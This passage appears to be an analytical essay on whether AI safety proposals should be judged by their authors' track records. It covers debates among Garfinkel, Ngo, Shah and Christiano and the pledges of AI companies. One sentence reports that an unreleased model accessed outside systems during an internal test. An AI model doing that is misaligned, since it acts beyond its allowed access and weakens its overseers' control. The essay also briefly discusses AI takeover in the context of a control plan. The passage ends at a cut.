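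Hahn and colleagues consider this compatible with their account, because a strong message leaves less room for a better source to increase belief. The explanation isn't entirely convincing. Anyone who sends spam can invent statistics, so the levelling out in their own model suggests there should be a large gap between the sources when the message cites scientific tests. With only 20 students in each condition, the experiment may have missed a real difference. The detailed message may also have made the email itself seem more reliable. Hahn and colleagues mention this possibility in general terms, noting that a new acquaintance who argues thoroughly seems more of an expert. If readers of safety proposals react the same way, an author who writes detailed and persuasive ones may keep readers' trust despite a bad record.

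The experiments are indirect evidence about failed proposals because the unreliable source was a dubious email, not a person whose earlier claims had turned out false. The students also could not check whether anyone had run the fifty experiments or tested the drink, so the results mainly concern testimony. They suggest that people naturally consider both source and content, but not that people would give five failures the right weight.

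### Garfinkel on Yudkowsky

Probably the best-known use of this view in AI safety concerns Yudkowsky. Garfinkel (2022), in *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates*, argued that people should be wary of deferring too much to him about AI risk. Yudkowsky had begun saying publicly that misaligned AI was virtually certain to kill everyone. Garfinkel later explained that he wrote the post partly because Yudkowsky's essay "Death with Dignity" had a large effect on readers despite containing no substantial new arguments. To the extent that readers became more worried because Yudkowsky was worried, they were relying on his testimony.

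Most of Garfinkel's examples are forecasts or arguments about risk, such as a 1999 prediction that transformative nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and cause human extinction by default. But one group concerns plans and designs. In the early 2000s, Yudkowsky and a small team at the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) wanted to build a "seed AI" that could improve itself until it was smarter than humans. In 2001 he apparently expected the team's AI to reach that point between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. As Garfinkel understands it, the plan was also a safety proposal, since the institute thought only an aligned superintelligence could arrive in time to manage the dangers of nanotechnology.

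Garfinkel lists three pieces of work connected with the plan. The first was Flare, a new programming language for writing a seed AI. Its documentation, which Yudkowsky may or may not have written, promised solutions to problems that nobody could realistically solve in any other language. The second, "Coding a Transhuman AI", described itself as the first serious attempt to design an AI with the potential to become smarter than people. The third was the paper "Levels of Organization in General Intelligence". By 2005 Yudkowsky thought a successor to its theory might allow a handful of brilliant people to build such an AI.

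No such AI appeared by 2010 or 2020. Garfinkel's evidence about the designs is weaker. He says he hadn't evaluated Flare, had only skimmed "Coding a Transhuman AI" and hadn't properly read "Levels of Organization". He suspected that the work hadn't held up, partly because it hadn't been of much clear use in developing AI. This is some evidence that the designs were unproductive, but it doesn't refute any of them. The confident predictions about what the team would achieve are stronger evidence for his purpose, because their failure doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the designs.

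Garfinkel inferred from the whole list that Yudkowsky's record was at best fairly mixed, and that he tended to express dramatic views with too much confidence. He concluded that people should not defer to Yudkowsky on AI risk more than to anyone else who is smart and has thought about it for a long time. In terms of the formula, he was arguing for a lower likelihood ratio for Yudkowsky's word.

Garfinkel did not conclude that Yudkowsky's estimate must be wrong or that AI is safe. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a low-to-mid single-digit percentage, which he called extremely high. He also wrote that Yudkowsky's arguments were "highly worthwhile" to read and reflect on, and noted that Yudkowsky doesn't ask people to defer to him. Garfinkel had criticised the arguments separately, including in a long interview that Lempel, Wiblin and Harris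 (2020) published as *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*. Yudkowsky's record was relevant instead to how far to trust his conclusion apart from the arguments for it.

Yudkowsky's old designs are weaker evidence about his new risk estimate than his old forecasts are. He was too optimistic about what his team could build, while his later estimate is extremely pessimistic. The designs are relevant to the estimate only if the same overconfidence led to both. They would be more directly relevant if he now proposed another design for a safe AI and asked people to accept it on his word.

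In his later reflections on the discussion, Garfinkel said it would be fair to call his post's central thesis "importantly under-supported". He had acknowledged reasons to give Yudkowsky's views extra weight, such as his long experience with the subject, but had done little to compare them with the failures. He thought he should have either defended the thesis more fully or presented the examples only as some evidence about Yudkowsky's reliability.

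Garfinkel still maintained that a person's record is evidence of how reliable their predictions are, and that people should publicly discuss the records of influential thinkers. He wanted them to ask what the person had got right as well as wrong, whether the predictions were justified at the time, and whether there is reason to think the person won't repeat the mistakes. He gave the example of the grantmaker Holden Karnofsky, who was once publicly dismissive of AI risk, changed his mind, and wrote an analysis of why he had been dismissive. Garfinkel thought this could count in favour of Karnofsky's future judgment. By contrast, he thought Yudkowsky had never publicly taken account of the mistakes on the list, although Yudkowsky had disavowed his pre-2003 work in general terms.

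Garfinkel described his examples as cherry-picked, so they can't show how often Yudkowsky is right. Some critics, including the AI researcher Richard Ngo, objected that anyone who does pioneering work will have a mixed record.

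## The view that failed ideas are the price of original work

In the comments under *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, Ngo objected to Garfinkel's conclusion that Yudkowsky deserved no more deference than other smart people with long experience of the subject. He called it "transparently false" and said hardly anyone alive had thought better about such a hard subject than Yudkowsky. He argued that opening up a new field is very different from forecasting the weather, and that "a mixed track record is the price of entry". If nobody could write a similar post about another researcher, he thought, it was almost always because that researcher had never made any big claims, largely for lack of the early insights.

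This view is partly about comparing records fairly. Suppose one researcher has published five bold methods that failed, and a colleague has never published a method. The colleague has avoided failure only by not publishing, so his record gives readers no reason to think his first method is more likely to succeed than the field's average method.

Ngo also had an explanation for why quiet people look reliable. Some people state the probability they reach through their own reasoning, while others first adjust it for what everybody else thinks. The second group may seem more reliable even if they understand the subject less well. Readers who defer to them are then relying on people who also defer to others, and the few who think for themselves in public lose influence because of a handful of cherry-picked mistakes.

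Another commenter worried that fewer people will try speculative ideas if one failure leads others to dismiss whatever they propose next. Someone who spends years on a speculative idea that fails has already lost time and usually money. The risk of discouraging such work is a good reason for funders and colleagues to be forgiving, but it doesn't make her next idea any more likely to work.

### Originality and calibration

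A person is well calibrated if the things she calls 90% likely happen about 90% of the time. Someone can be badly calibrated and still produce original ideas that deserve attention. Garfinkel didn't dispute Yudkowsky's originality, but replied to Ngo that it was a separate matter from how much weight to give his probabilities. Ngo accepted the distinction but thought originality mattered more in choosing whom to defer to. In his view, there are so many possible ideas about the future of AI that deference is mainly useful for finding out which ones to take seriously. He also thought that a few people produce most of the important ideas, and that hindsight makes the early arguments about AI risk seem easier to invent than they were.

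Garfinkel doubted that being first to an idea is strong evidence of being right about it. The first person to take the covid lab-leak theory seriously is not necessarily the best judge today of whether it is true. Pioneers may be attached to their theories, and people can be early because they are so confident that they reach a conclusion before the evidence supports it. He still thought people should defer somewhat more to pioneers, other things being equal.

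Ngo's defence of Yudkowsky also relies on successes. He pointed out that many alignment researchers now share a long list of Yudkowsky's views, and that the effective altruism community, which tries to work out how to do the most good, had moved strongly toward Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade. The hypothetical researcher with five failed methods has no comparable successes, and her failures alone don't distinguish her from a crank.

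Five failures in a row are only weak evidence that a researcher is a crank rather than a productive original thinker. If a productive original thinker's methods work one time in ten, she has a 59% chance of failing five times in a row, while a crank whose methods never work is certain to. Five failures are therefore only about 1.7 times as likely from the crank. A reader deciding whether the researcher is worth attention would learn more from looking at what the five ideas were.

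### Combining advice instead of probabilities

Ngo proposed a way of deferring to someone who is original and overconfident. The reader first corrects for the overconfidence. If Yudkowsky gives 90% to the claims behind his research and is about twice as confident as he should be, the reader treats this as 45%. The reader then weighs the corrected worldview, meaning Yudkowsky's whole connected set of beliefs about AI, alongside other people's worldviews. Ngo suggested giving it about 30% of the weight. Finally, the reader works out which actions follow from each worldview and looks for a compromise between them.

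The last step is unusual, because most people who defer to several experts try to average their probabilities. *Making decisions using multiple worldviews* (Ngo 2022) explains how this can go wrong, using the example of someone thinking of applying to MIT. Under one worldview, she will very likely get in and very likely regret going. Under another, she has almost no chance of getting in but would very likely be happy there. With invented figures of 90% and 10%, her chance of getting in and being happy is 9% under each worldview. If she averages the probabilities of admission and happiness separately, she gets 50% for each, and so a 25% chance of both. Applying wouldn't be worth much effort under either worldview, but averaging makes her prospects look better than they do under either one.

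*Deferring* (Cotton-Barratt, 2022) distinguishes deferring on questions of fact from deferring on what to do. Ngo's method is for deferring on what to do, so it needs a different kind of track record, one that shows how useful each person's past advice was. Someone who never believes extreme claims will be right far more often than wrong, but the few extreme claims that turn out true may matter more than all the rest. Ngo concludes that readers should care more about whether a person's predictions were new and pointed in the right direction than about whether the probabilities were exact. He thinks overconfidence may hardly change a person's advice, because an overconfident person often ranks her options in the same order as a well-calibrated one would.

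### Shah's objections

The alignment researcher Rohin Shah thought Ngo was generalising from the needs of researchers. People developing new ideas mostly need to know which ones to take seriously, but people making decisions now also need the probabilities. Shah's example was whether funders should move nearly all their biosecurity money to AI. If AI has a 99.99% chance of killing everyone, preventing pandemics makes a long-term difference in only one future out of 10,000. If the chance is below 50%, as Shah believed, the value of that work falls by less than half, so its value under the two estimates differs by almost four orders of magnitude. Shah had the 99.99% figure second-hand, and another participant guessed that Yudkowsky's real estimate was around 95%, but even that would cut the value of biosecurity work by a factor of 20.

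Shah also gave the example of what to give newcomers to read. He thought a representative set of alignment papers had a more than 50% chance of helping someone become an effective researcher, and he guessed that Yudkowsky would put the chance under 1%.

Ngo replied that Shah was taking Yudkowsky's answers one at a time and ignoring how they fit together. Yudkowsky apparently also thought that extra money could do very little about AI, so moving the biosecurity money there doesn't follow from his worldview. To show how little the choice of weight might matter, Ngo took another of Shah's examples, an organisation to solve Yudkowsky's health problems so that he could do more research. He assumed that its value depended mainly on whether a few of Yudkowsky's key claims were right. Yudkowsky gives them 90%, and everyone else, like Ngo himself, gives them 10%. A funder who defers to Yudkowsky no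 more than to a typical safety researcher uses a figure of about 0.1. A funder who follows Ngo's method gets:

0.3 × 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.205

The calculation gives 30% of the weight to Yudkowsky's 90%, halved for overconfidence, and 70% to everyone else's 10%. The organisation looks about twice as valuable to the second funder as to the first. Ngo thought that a factor of two should very rarely change a grant decision in a field as uncertain as alignment.

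Shah called this a crazy way to work out cost-effectiveness. Suppose one person is 70% sure that the advocates of deworming children are right and another is 50% sure. Dividing one figure by the other gives 1.4, but that ratio doesn't indicate whether deworming does more good than handing out cash. He said the same reasoning would imply that no project could be more than ten times as valuable as another that a critic thinks is good.

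He seems to be right about the calculation. It varies the chance that Yudkowsky is correct but holds fixed how much the organisation would achieve if he is, and people may differ most about that achievement. A factor of two also matters when the options are close. If the best alternative grant were worth 0.15 on the same scale, Ngo's two funders would make opposite choices. Another commenter said that close decisions with high stakes on both sides are common in nuclear policy and AI alignment. Ngo replied that altruistic people should mostly avoid alignment projects whose expected benefits are less than twice their expected harms.

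Ngo's better reply was that he didn't want to average the value of projects across worldviews at all. Shah restated the proposal as choosing a panel of people, giving each a weight, and dividing resources among their recommended policies in proportion to those weights. Ngo accepted this with some changes. Shah agreed that it was reasonable and that most of his earlier calculations didn't apply to it. But he noted that moving someone's weight from 0.5 to 0.3 would still redirect a fifth of all the resources, which he called "pretty large."

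Ngo expected the effect to be smaller in practice. Each worldview could bargain for control of the decisions it cares about most and give up the others, and in 2022 he thought the alignment field didn't know how to use more money anyway. Shah answered that bargaining can prevent waste but can't create more money or time. The weights would also affect how many newcomers join each research programme and which policies people lobby for. Shah has the stronger case here, at least for scarce resources.

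### Scoring past advice

Ngo wanted to weight people by how well their past recommendations would have worked out for someone in the reader's position. He imagined a version of the futurist Ray Kurzweil who correctly foresees that computing power will drive AI progress but believes that individuals can't affect the future. This Kurzweil's advice would be useless even though his predictions were excellent.

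Shah agreed that past advice would be the better guide if anyone could measure it without much noise, but he thought that was extremely hard. In his rough scoring, he gave past advice 7 out of 10 for how well it correlates with a person's future impact and only 1 for how easy it is to evaluate. He gave stated beliefs 3 for correlation and 5 for ease, and the coherence of a person's worldview 2 and 3. Ngo would have given coherence 5 for correlation, because he thought the largest impacts often come from strong, coherent views. Shah replied that most experts are already coherent about their own subject, so coherence does little to distinguish them.

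They tried the test on Yudkowsky. Ngo thought Yudkowsky was an easy case, since he had mainly gotten people working on alignment much earlier. Shah agreed that this was probably good overall, but he didn't know how many of them would have taken up the work anyway. He had also heard several machine-learning researchers dismiss "that crazy stuff from Yudkowsky", and wondered whether forceful rhetoric had drawn others to the wrong problems. Ngo's summary also leaves out the early plan to build a seed AI, which would have been a poor investment for anyone who backed it expecting a superhuman AI by 2010.

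Ngo conceded that advice is harder to score than predictions. A worldview may include advice for a dozen areas of life, but someone who enters only one of them can test only that part of the advice, whereas predictions about all twelve can eventually be checked. In practice, he would therefore still use predictions to estimate the quality of the advice. Shah accepted this. They also agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident, that nobody should choose whom to defer to by calculating a formal accuracy score, and that deference matters for people who have to make decisions now.

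### Reading a proposal and adopting it

A safety proposal is a piece of advice, so Ngo's test applies to it more directly than to a forecast. On his view, the five failed methods count against the researcher if people who followed her recommendations would have done badly. A method can fail and still have been worth recommending to some people. If the failure was informative, the method may have been worth a year of somebody's time, although a company that relied on it to keep a model safe would have regretted doing so.

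The same record can justify reading her sixth proposal but not adopting it, as some invented figures show. Suppose 2% of her methods work, and each one that works is worth 1,000 units. Suppose also that reading and testing a proposal takes effort worth 1 unit and reliably shows whether the method works. Reading and testing hers is then worth 20 units on average, before subtracting the effort. A cautious colleague's methods work 20% of the time but are worth only 20 units each when they work, so reading and testing his is worth 4. Her proposal should be read first, even though his is ten times as likely to work. But if relying on a method that doesn't work does 100 units of harm, adopting hers without testing it would lose 78 units on average.

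Her place in the pile depends entirely on the 1,000 units assigned to her methods when they work. If they were worth no more than her colleague's when they worked, reading one would be worth 0.4 units, too little to justify the effort of reading it. The reader therefore needs some reason, beyond their originality, to think her ideas would matter a great deal if they were right.

On these terms, Ngo's view is compatible with discounting. The 2% is already a discount, and Ngo applied one himself when he halved Yudkowsky's probabilities. He assigned Yudkowsky's worldview only 15 or 20%, but wanted people to give it more attention than almost anyone else's. Garfinkel recommended reading Yudkowsky's arguments. Neither defended rejecting a proposal unread because its author had been wrong before. Ngo's argument also doesn't imply that a proposal is more likely to work because its author's earlier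 failures were original.

Ngo and Garfinkel still differ over how much overconfidence matters, and Garfinkel's concern seems more important for decisions about adoption. Ngo is right that an overconfident author may rank her own ideas in the same order as a well-calibrated one would, and someone choosing among those ideas needs only the ranking. But a company deciding whether to rely on her method needs to know whether it is safe enough. If the company requires an 80% chance that the method works and has only her estimate to go on, it will go ahead if it believes her figure of 90% and refuse if it corrects that figure to 45%.

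## The view that a record matters when a proposal depends on its authors' conduct

A company can test an alignment method before relying on it, whoever invented it, but nobody can test a promise in the same way. When an AI developer says it will stop training a model that proves dangerous, the promise protects people only if the developer keeps it, perhaps when stopping would cost a great deal of money and let a competitor get ahead. Whether the developer kept its earlier promises is therefore relevant to whether the proposal would work.

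A simple equation shows where the author comes in:

P(developer stops a dangerous model) = P(tests raise an alarm) × P(developer stops, given an alarm)

Suppose two developers publish identical policies, with tests that catch 90% of dangerous models. If one developer would act on 90% of alarms and the other on only 30%, the policy would stop 81% of dangerous models at the first and 27% at the second. A reader can't tell from the policy which developer would act on more alarms. Yudkowsky's equation therefore can't hold here, and bringing up a developer's past is not an ad hominem, because it bears on whether the policy would work.

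A single broken promise can also be more informative than several failed methods. Suppose a reader thinks a developer is equally likely to keep 90% or 30% of its promises that require sacrifice, and it then breaks one. A broken promise is seven times as likely from the less reliable kind of developer, so she should now be about 88% sure that it is that kind. Her estimate of the chance that it will keep the next promise should fall from 60% to about 38%. In the earlier example, five failed methods were only 3.7 times as probable if the researcher's word was worthless. Good researchers often fail, whereas a developer that means to keep a promise usually can. The comparison assumes that the two promises are alike, because keeping an easy promise is weak evidence that a developer will keep one that requires sacrifice.

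Conduct also matters when a plan depends on its authors' judgement. Suppose a laboratory says it must build more powerful models to learn how to make them safe. The plan can work only if the people running it would notice if the models were becoming powerful faster than they were becoming safe, and would then change course even though their salaries and reputations depended on carrying on. Whether the same people noticed last time is therefore relevant evidence.

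### From scalable oversight to ChatGPT

Ngo, who defended Yudkowsky's originality in 2022, made an argument of this kind about other alignment researchers in *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization* (Ngo, 2026). It traces how people who wanted to make AI safe came to build some of the most commercially successful AI systems. Ngo had worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and he counts his own behaviour there among the failures.

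His history begins around 2018 with three proposals for scalable oversight. In Paul Christiano's iterated amplification, many copies of a model that imitates people would work together to do things that one copy could not, and the group would ideally be as safe as each copy. In Geoffrey Irving's debate proposal, AI systems would argue against each other in front of a human judge. In Jan Leike's recursive reward modelling, people would judge a model's work with help from models they had already trained. All three needed a way to train a model on expensive human judgements, so RLHF looked like a sensible first step.

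Researchers first used RLHF to teach simple behaviours in toy environments and then applied it to language models. At OpenAI this work led to InstructGPT, a model trained to follow instructions. Meanwhile John Schulman, another OpenAI researcher, was working on WebGPT, which could browse the internet. Ngo remembers him saying something to the effect that models that could look things up would be more honest. ChatGPT took ideas from InstructGPT and, as Ngo understands it, much of its code from WebGPT. Its launch in 2022 brought many billions of dollars into AI. By then Irving had moved to DeepMind, where he helped start the company's first large language model and led work on Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. Anthropic, whose chief executive Dario Amodei had run OpenAI's safety team, developed a similar assistant.

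The researchers had justified RLHF as a step toward something better. Ngo writes that "to a first approximation, this next thing never came." In his account, Anthropic instead handed more and more of the checking to AI systems, starting with a method that replaced people's ratings with a model's. He knows of only two attempts at more principled research on scalable oversight at OpenAI, and says neither went very far. Researchers have since developed some substantial theory about debate, though Ngo hasn't seen a significant insight in it.

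### Pessimization

Ngo uses the term *pessimization* for a tendency to push toward the opposite of one's stated goals, though not necessarily as far as the worst possible outcome. The stated goal here was to advance alignment faster than capabilities (what AI systems can do).

One commenter objected to the word "pessimize". On its natural reading, people have pessimized a goal only if it would be in better shape had they done nothing, and he thought alignment researchers had made things better by that standard. Another replied that the researchers may still have done worse than they would have by following an obvious alternative, such as staying out of the AI companies. That is a quite different and milder charge, and Ngo's evidence is mostly about it.

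Ngo says he isn't confident that speeding up AI has been bad for the world, because working that out would take more foresight than he has. He is confident that neither people who pessimize nor communities that fail to hold them accountable can be trusted with great power. He bases this conclusion on two kinds of evidence.

First, someone with enough foresight who wanted only to build more capable AI would have done nearly everything in the RLHF papers. The papers are therefore about as likely under that motive as under a concern for safety (a likelihood ratio near 1), so they don't show whether the researchers were sincere.

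Ngo also points to how people defended rapid progress. Many argued that if easy improvements pile up unused, creating an "overhang", someone will later make them all at once, so making them now should lead to a smoother and safer transition. Ngo thinks researchers applied this argument to whichever part of AI they happened to be speeding up, and assumed that some other bottleneck would slow things down later. He remembers Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, arguing that faster progress in algorithms would help use up an overhang in computing hardware. Ngo later heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums to build chip factories, which would add to the hardware, and concluded that Altman had been lying about his motives. This mismatch between argument and action is better evidence about conduct than anything in the RLHF papers, although part of it rests only on Ngo's recollection.

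One commenter defended the overhang argument by pointing out that it was about the most dangerous period passing more slowly if it came when there was less hardware to run AI on, not about powerful AI arriving later. A slower dangerous period remains possible even if AI systems start to improve their own software, as many now expect.

Ngo wants a new norm: when people defend their work by saying what would have happened without it, and nobody can check, others should presume they are rationalizing unless they have shown a lot of integrity, for example by publicly criticising an employer. A person's record would then decide how much weight her argument gets. The critic who had objected to Ngo's vocabulary thought this would rule out too many good plans, and preferred that people do their best with hard questions even if they sometimes rationalized. Ngo's norm seems fair for arguments that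 only the author could confirm, but it would be a mistake to apply it to a proof or a repeatable experiment.

### Christiano's defence of RLHF

Christiano (2023) had already answered much of this charge in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, where he explains why he worked on RLHF from 2017 to 2020 and why he would still defend the decision. Before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI on costly human evaluations, so they took no interest in the deeper problems with doing so. He wanted to show that the basic method worked and then get people working on its flaws. He also thought it was hard to make progress on a more advanced problem when nobody had built the simple solution or seen it fail.

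Christiano first wrote about the approach in 2015, before he joined OpenAI, which makes it less likely that he invented the justification afterwards. He hoped to have a prototype of amplification with language models by the end of 2018, but says his timelines were about two and a half times too optimistic. His team later began studying tasks in which people needed AI help with parts of the problem. He left OpenAI at the start of 2021 to return to theory.

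Christiano guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had done harm by bringing powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days, and that it put him among the top 100 people accelerating AI, though not the top ten. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where the post appeared, was baffled because he thought RLHF was approximately the only difference between ChatGPT and its predecessor GPT-3, and that ChatGPT alone was equivalent to something like $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. Christiano replied that ChatGPT mattered because it was easy to use and because people hadn't realised how good language models already were. He thought they would have found out soon anyway, and that training on examples of good conversations would have worked about as well as RLHF.

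Ngo doubts this. OpenAI reported that its raters preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of a model without RLHF that had more than 100 times as many parameters. The AI researcher Beth Barnes noted that this result probably exaggerates the effect of RLHF, because OpenAI had trained InstructGPT to please those raters. Ngo conceded in the comments that correcting for this might shrink the difference a lot, but he still found it suspicious that Christiano had published the result and then left it out of his analysis.

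In a further reply to Habryka, Christiano said somebody would almost certainly have built RLHF without him, and named Schulman as a likely candidate. He also volunteered the argument against his work's impact that he found most compelling. Most of the follow-up methods hadn't worked that well on GPT-3, he said, though they seemed to have started working since. If that argument is right, being early to RLHF gained less time for the next step than he had hoped.

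Christiano makes a good case that RLHF was a reasonable first step, though neither he nor Habryka can show how much it sped up AI, because nobody can observe a world without it. His case also doesn't settle Ngo's question about conduct, which is whether the people who took that step would have stopped if the later ones failed to appear. Christiano's departure from OpenAI counts in his favour here. One commenter said that anyone who believed Ngo's story about prestige and influence should be surprised that Christiano and Jacob Hilton, who had worked on WebGPT, both left for a small organisation doing alignment theory. Ngo answered that the returns from working at such a company diminish after a few years, so leaving is consistent with his view. Perhaps it is, but if his theory of their motives fits both staying and leaving, their leaving gives it little support.

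### Was alignment just harder?

Other critics of Ngo think the history can be explained without appealing to anyone's character. They say capabilities were much easier to advance than alignment, especially while models were weak, and telling the world how important advanced AI would be was bound to make some people race to build it. There may never have been a feasible way to get more alignment for each unit of capability. Another commenter thought honest disagreement explains much of the rest, because someone who expects AI systems to do 90% of the alignment work will see less harm in making them more capable, without deceiving himself.

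If alignment was just harder than capabilities, the history is weak evidence that the researchers behaved badly, but it is still evidence about their next plan. A new project that promises more alignment than capability faces the same difficulty, even if the people running it are honest and careful. So critics can reject Ngo's account of the researchers' motives and still share some of his pessimism about what they will do next.

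### Restraint leaves no record

Jan Kulveit, who works with the Prague research group Alignment of Complex Systems, raised a problem with judging people by their conduct. At a retreat in early 2023, his group discussed several ways to make language models more capable, such as giving them space to write out their thoughts. The members decided not to publish these ideas and went on with other work. They got almost no credit for this, and the group had trouble keeping people and raising money. Kulveit thought that if the group had pursued the ideas, it might have grown and made its members richer and better known.

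He made a similar point about Daniel Kokotajlo, whom Ngo praises for standing up to OpenAI. Kokotajlo could warn the public effectively because he had worked there. Someone with even better judgement might never have joined, and hardly anyone would have heard of them. Ngo replied that communities that reward restraint will achieve more in the long run. Others proposed that researchers publish an encrypted fingerprint of each idea they hold back and reveal the idea once someone else has used it. One participant who had considered this said that proving the idea was any good would take too much work. Another observed that anyone can claim not to have done something.

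Records of conduct therefore come mostly from people who sought influence, and they leave out much of what those people declined to do. In his essay, for example, Ngo contrasted researchers who kept risky findings to themselves with Amodei, who he said was unwilling to hold back even OpenAI's paper on "scaling laws", which did a lot to convince academics that much more powerful AI might be possible. Commenters told him that OpenAI had withheld the paper for about six months and that a well-placed source had said Amodei opposed publishing it. Ngo explained that he had no inside information and had based his claim on the fact that Amodei led the work. He withdrew the claim, though he still found the new account puzzling.

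The correction doesn't affect Ngo's main argument, but it shows that a well-connected insider can get a named person's conduct wrong by inferring motives from what became public. Much of the rest of the history depends on Ngo's memory and private conversations, and few readers could correct it.

### Automating alignment research

Ngo draws a lesson for the several companies that hope to use AI systems to do alignment research, a plan he thinks Anthropic has been pushing especially hard. He predicts that this work will speed up AI's improvement of itself much more than its supporters expect, because a model that is better at alignment research will also be better at capabilities research. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, a post that responds to his series, quotes his list of current strategies that he thinks may repeat old mistakes. The list includes building automated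 alignment researchers and trusting Anthropic too much, as people once trusted OpenAI.

Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team, gave the fullest answer. He thought the best argument for changing his career was that he follows much the same policy as Christiano and Leike did, that this policy made things worse, and that he should therefore drop it. Marks accepted that he would have made the same choices, and said he wouldn't argue that this time will be different. He disputed only the claim that the policy had made things worse. He said that today's models mostly don't cause the havoc they could, write out much of their reasoning in ordinary language, and are useful for work that is hard to grade. He thought alignment research deserved some of the credit.

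This is an unusually clean way to use a record. Marks doesn't ask readers to trust him more than his predecessors, and he names the factual question whose answer could change his mind. Unfortunately, Christiano and Habryka disagreed about that same question, which is what would have happened otherwise.

Marks describes the plan as a chain in which each generation of AI must fail to take over and must be able and willing to help make the next one safe. Ngo objected that nobody can measure how close a system is to taking over, so a company could keep believing the plan was working until it failed. If Ngo is right, much depends on how readily the company's staff would admit that something had gone wrong. Marks suggested that others might judge him by whether he would be glad for every developer to learn from his research. If he would, he probably isn't doing it to help Anthropic win. He added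 that he has been publishing less lately, partly because some of the work is commercially valuable, and that this might be a bad sign.

### OpenAI's compute pledge and its safety cases

Company pledges are easier to assess than motives because the company states in advance what would count as keeping them. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team, led by Leike and the company's co-founder Ilya Sutskever, to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by that date, to be spent over four years. It disbanded the team in May 2024 after both leaders had left, and told Bloomberg that it was integrating the group more deeply into its other research. In *OpenAI Promised 20% of Its Computing Power to Combat the Most Dangerous Kind of AI*, Kahn (2024) cited sources who said the company had never delivered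 the computing power.

OpenAI could have closed the team and still kept its promise of computing power by using the same amount for alignment elsewhere. The allegation that it never delivered the computing power is more serious. The promised amount was fixed in 2023, so it would have become a smaller share of OpenAI's resources, and easier to provide, as the company acquired more hardware. But outsiders couldn't see how much the team received, so they have to weigh unnamed sources against the company.

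In September 2026 OpenAI proposed safety cases for frontier training, the training of the most capable models. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as an organised, defensible argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Safety-critical industries have long used them. Applying them to training makes sense because a model can do damage before it is released. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that an unreleased OpenAI model had accessed outside systems during an internal test.

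A safety case is much easier to inspect than a promise of computing power. An outsider who receives the whole case can look for gaps in the reasoning regardless of who wrote it. She still has to trust the company's test results, unless someone independent has checked them. A safety case for a training run also has to predict how a model will behave before the model exists, so it depends more on the company's judgement. Even a flawless case offers no protection if the company would still have gone ahead had it failed to make one.

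The law could take over some of that last burden. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, said the company wanted Congress to pass mandatory national safety requirements and would support state laws until then. OpenAI already separates its legal commitments from its voluntary ones. *OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026) explains how the company's practices match legal requirements in California and the European Union, and leaves practices that go beyond the law to the company's own Preparedness Framework. A regulator can enforce the legal requirements regardless of OpenAI's record, but the record matters for everything else, including safety cases while they remain voluntary.

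Part of that record is favorable. According to eWeek, OpenAI responded to the August incident by tightening its controls and pausing its largest planned run of reinforcement learning while it strengthened its safeguards. Pausing a run that large is costly, so it is better evidence of future conduct than a statement of principle. But OpenAI paused the run after a failure, and a safety case is supposed to get a run stopped before one happens.

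### Anthropic's pause pledge and its embedded evaluators

Anthropic released its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and its *Paris AI Summit* statement calls the policy the first of its kind. In it, the company pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor (2026), in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The reasoning is presumably that a pause by one company achieves little if an equally advanced rival carries on, and may leave a less careful company in front.

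That is a serious argument, but Anthropic could have foreseen the problem of competitors in 2023. The new condition also removes the pause when competition makes pausing hardest, which is when outsiders most needed a promise. Ngo would add that Amodei helped start the race while at OpenAI and now cites it as a reason for Anthropic to keep up.

Anthropic did change the policy openly, and nobody had reason to think it permanent. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, notes in its comparison *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that developers may update such policies as they learn more about the risks. A reader who took this into account in 2023 would have trusted the pledge less. An open withdrawal is also more useful to outsiders than a pledge that stays in the policy until the company fails to keep it, because they can now plan for a company that will not necessarily stop.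 However, anyone who had been relying on the pause loses that protection in either case.

In his September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Amodei called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate on the pace of progress, and for global cooperation. ANI (2026) reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* that Anthropic had committed to the evaluators on its own, and that Altman had pledged that OpenAI would do the same. These commitments go further than the policies METR compared, in which three developers said only that they intended to explore oversight by third parties or boards.

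If embedded evaluators could see Anthropic's training runs and test results, outsiders could rely on them instead of the company to report what it found, so the evaluators' own record and independence would matter. Outsiders would still depend on Anthropic to keep giving the evaluators access, especially when the results are embarrassing.

The evaluators would do less to ensure that a company acts on their findings. Anthropic withdrew a pledge to act on bad news, and an evaluator can deliver bad news without having any power to stop a training run. A few months earlier, Amodei had called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties and for a government agency able to block or withdraw models that pose unacceptable risks, on the pattern of American aviation regulation, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. With such an agency, Anthropic's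 willingness to stop would matter much less.

The equation at the start of the section gives a rough idea of the difference. Suppose a developer's own tests catch 60% of dangerous models and it acts on 30% of alarms, so it stops 18% of dangerous models. Evaluators who catch 90% would raise that share to 27%. If an agency then acted on 90% of the evaluators' alarms, the share would be 81%. The evaluators alone might raise it above 27% if they are free to publish what they find, since a company finds it harder to ignore a public warning.

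## Which failures belong on an author's record

People who hold these four views disagree about what counts as a failure, whether past failures predict new ones, how much of a proposal a reader can check without trusting its author, and whether readers can use a record fairly. What counts as a failure affects the other three questions because somebody has to compile the record, and a careless or hostile compiler can make almost anyone look unreliable.

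### Missing denominators

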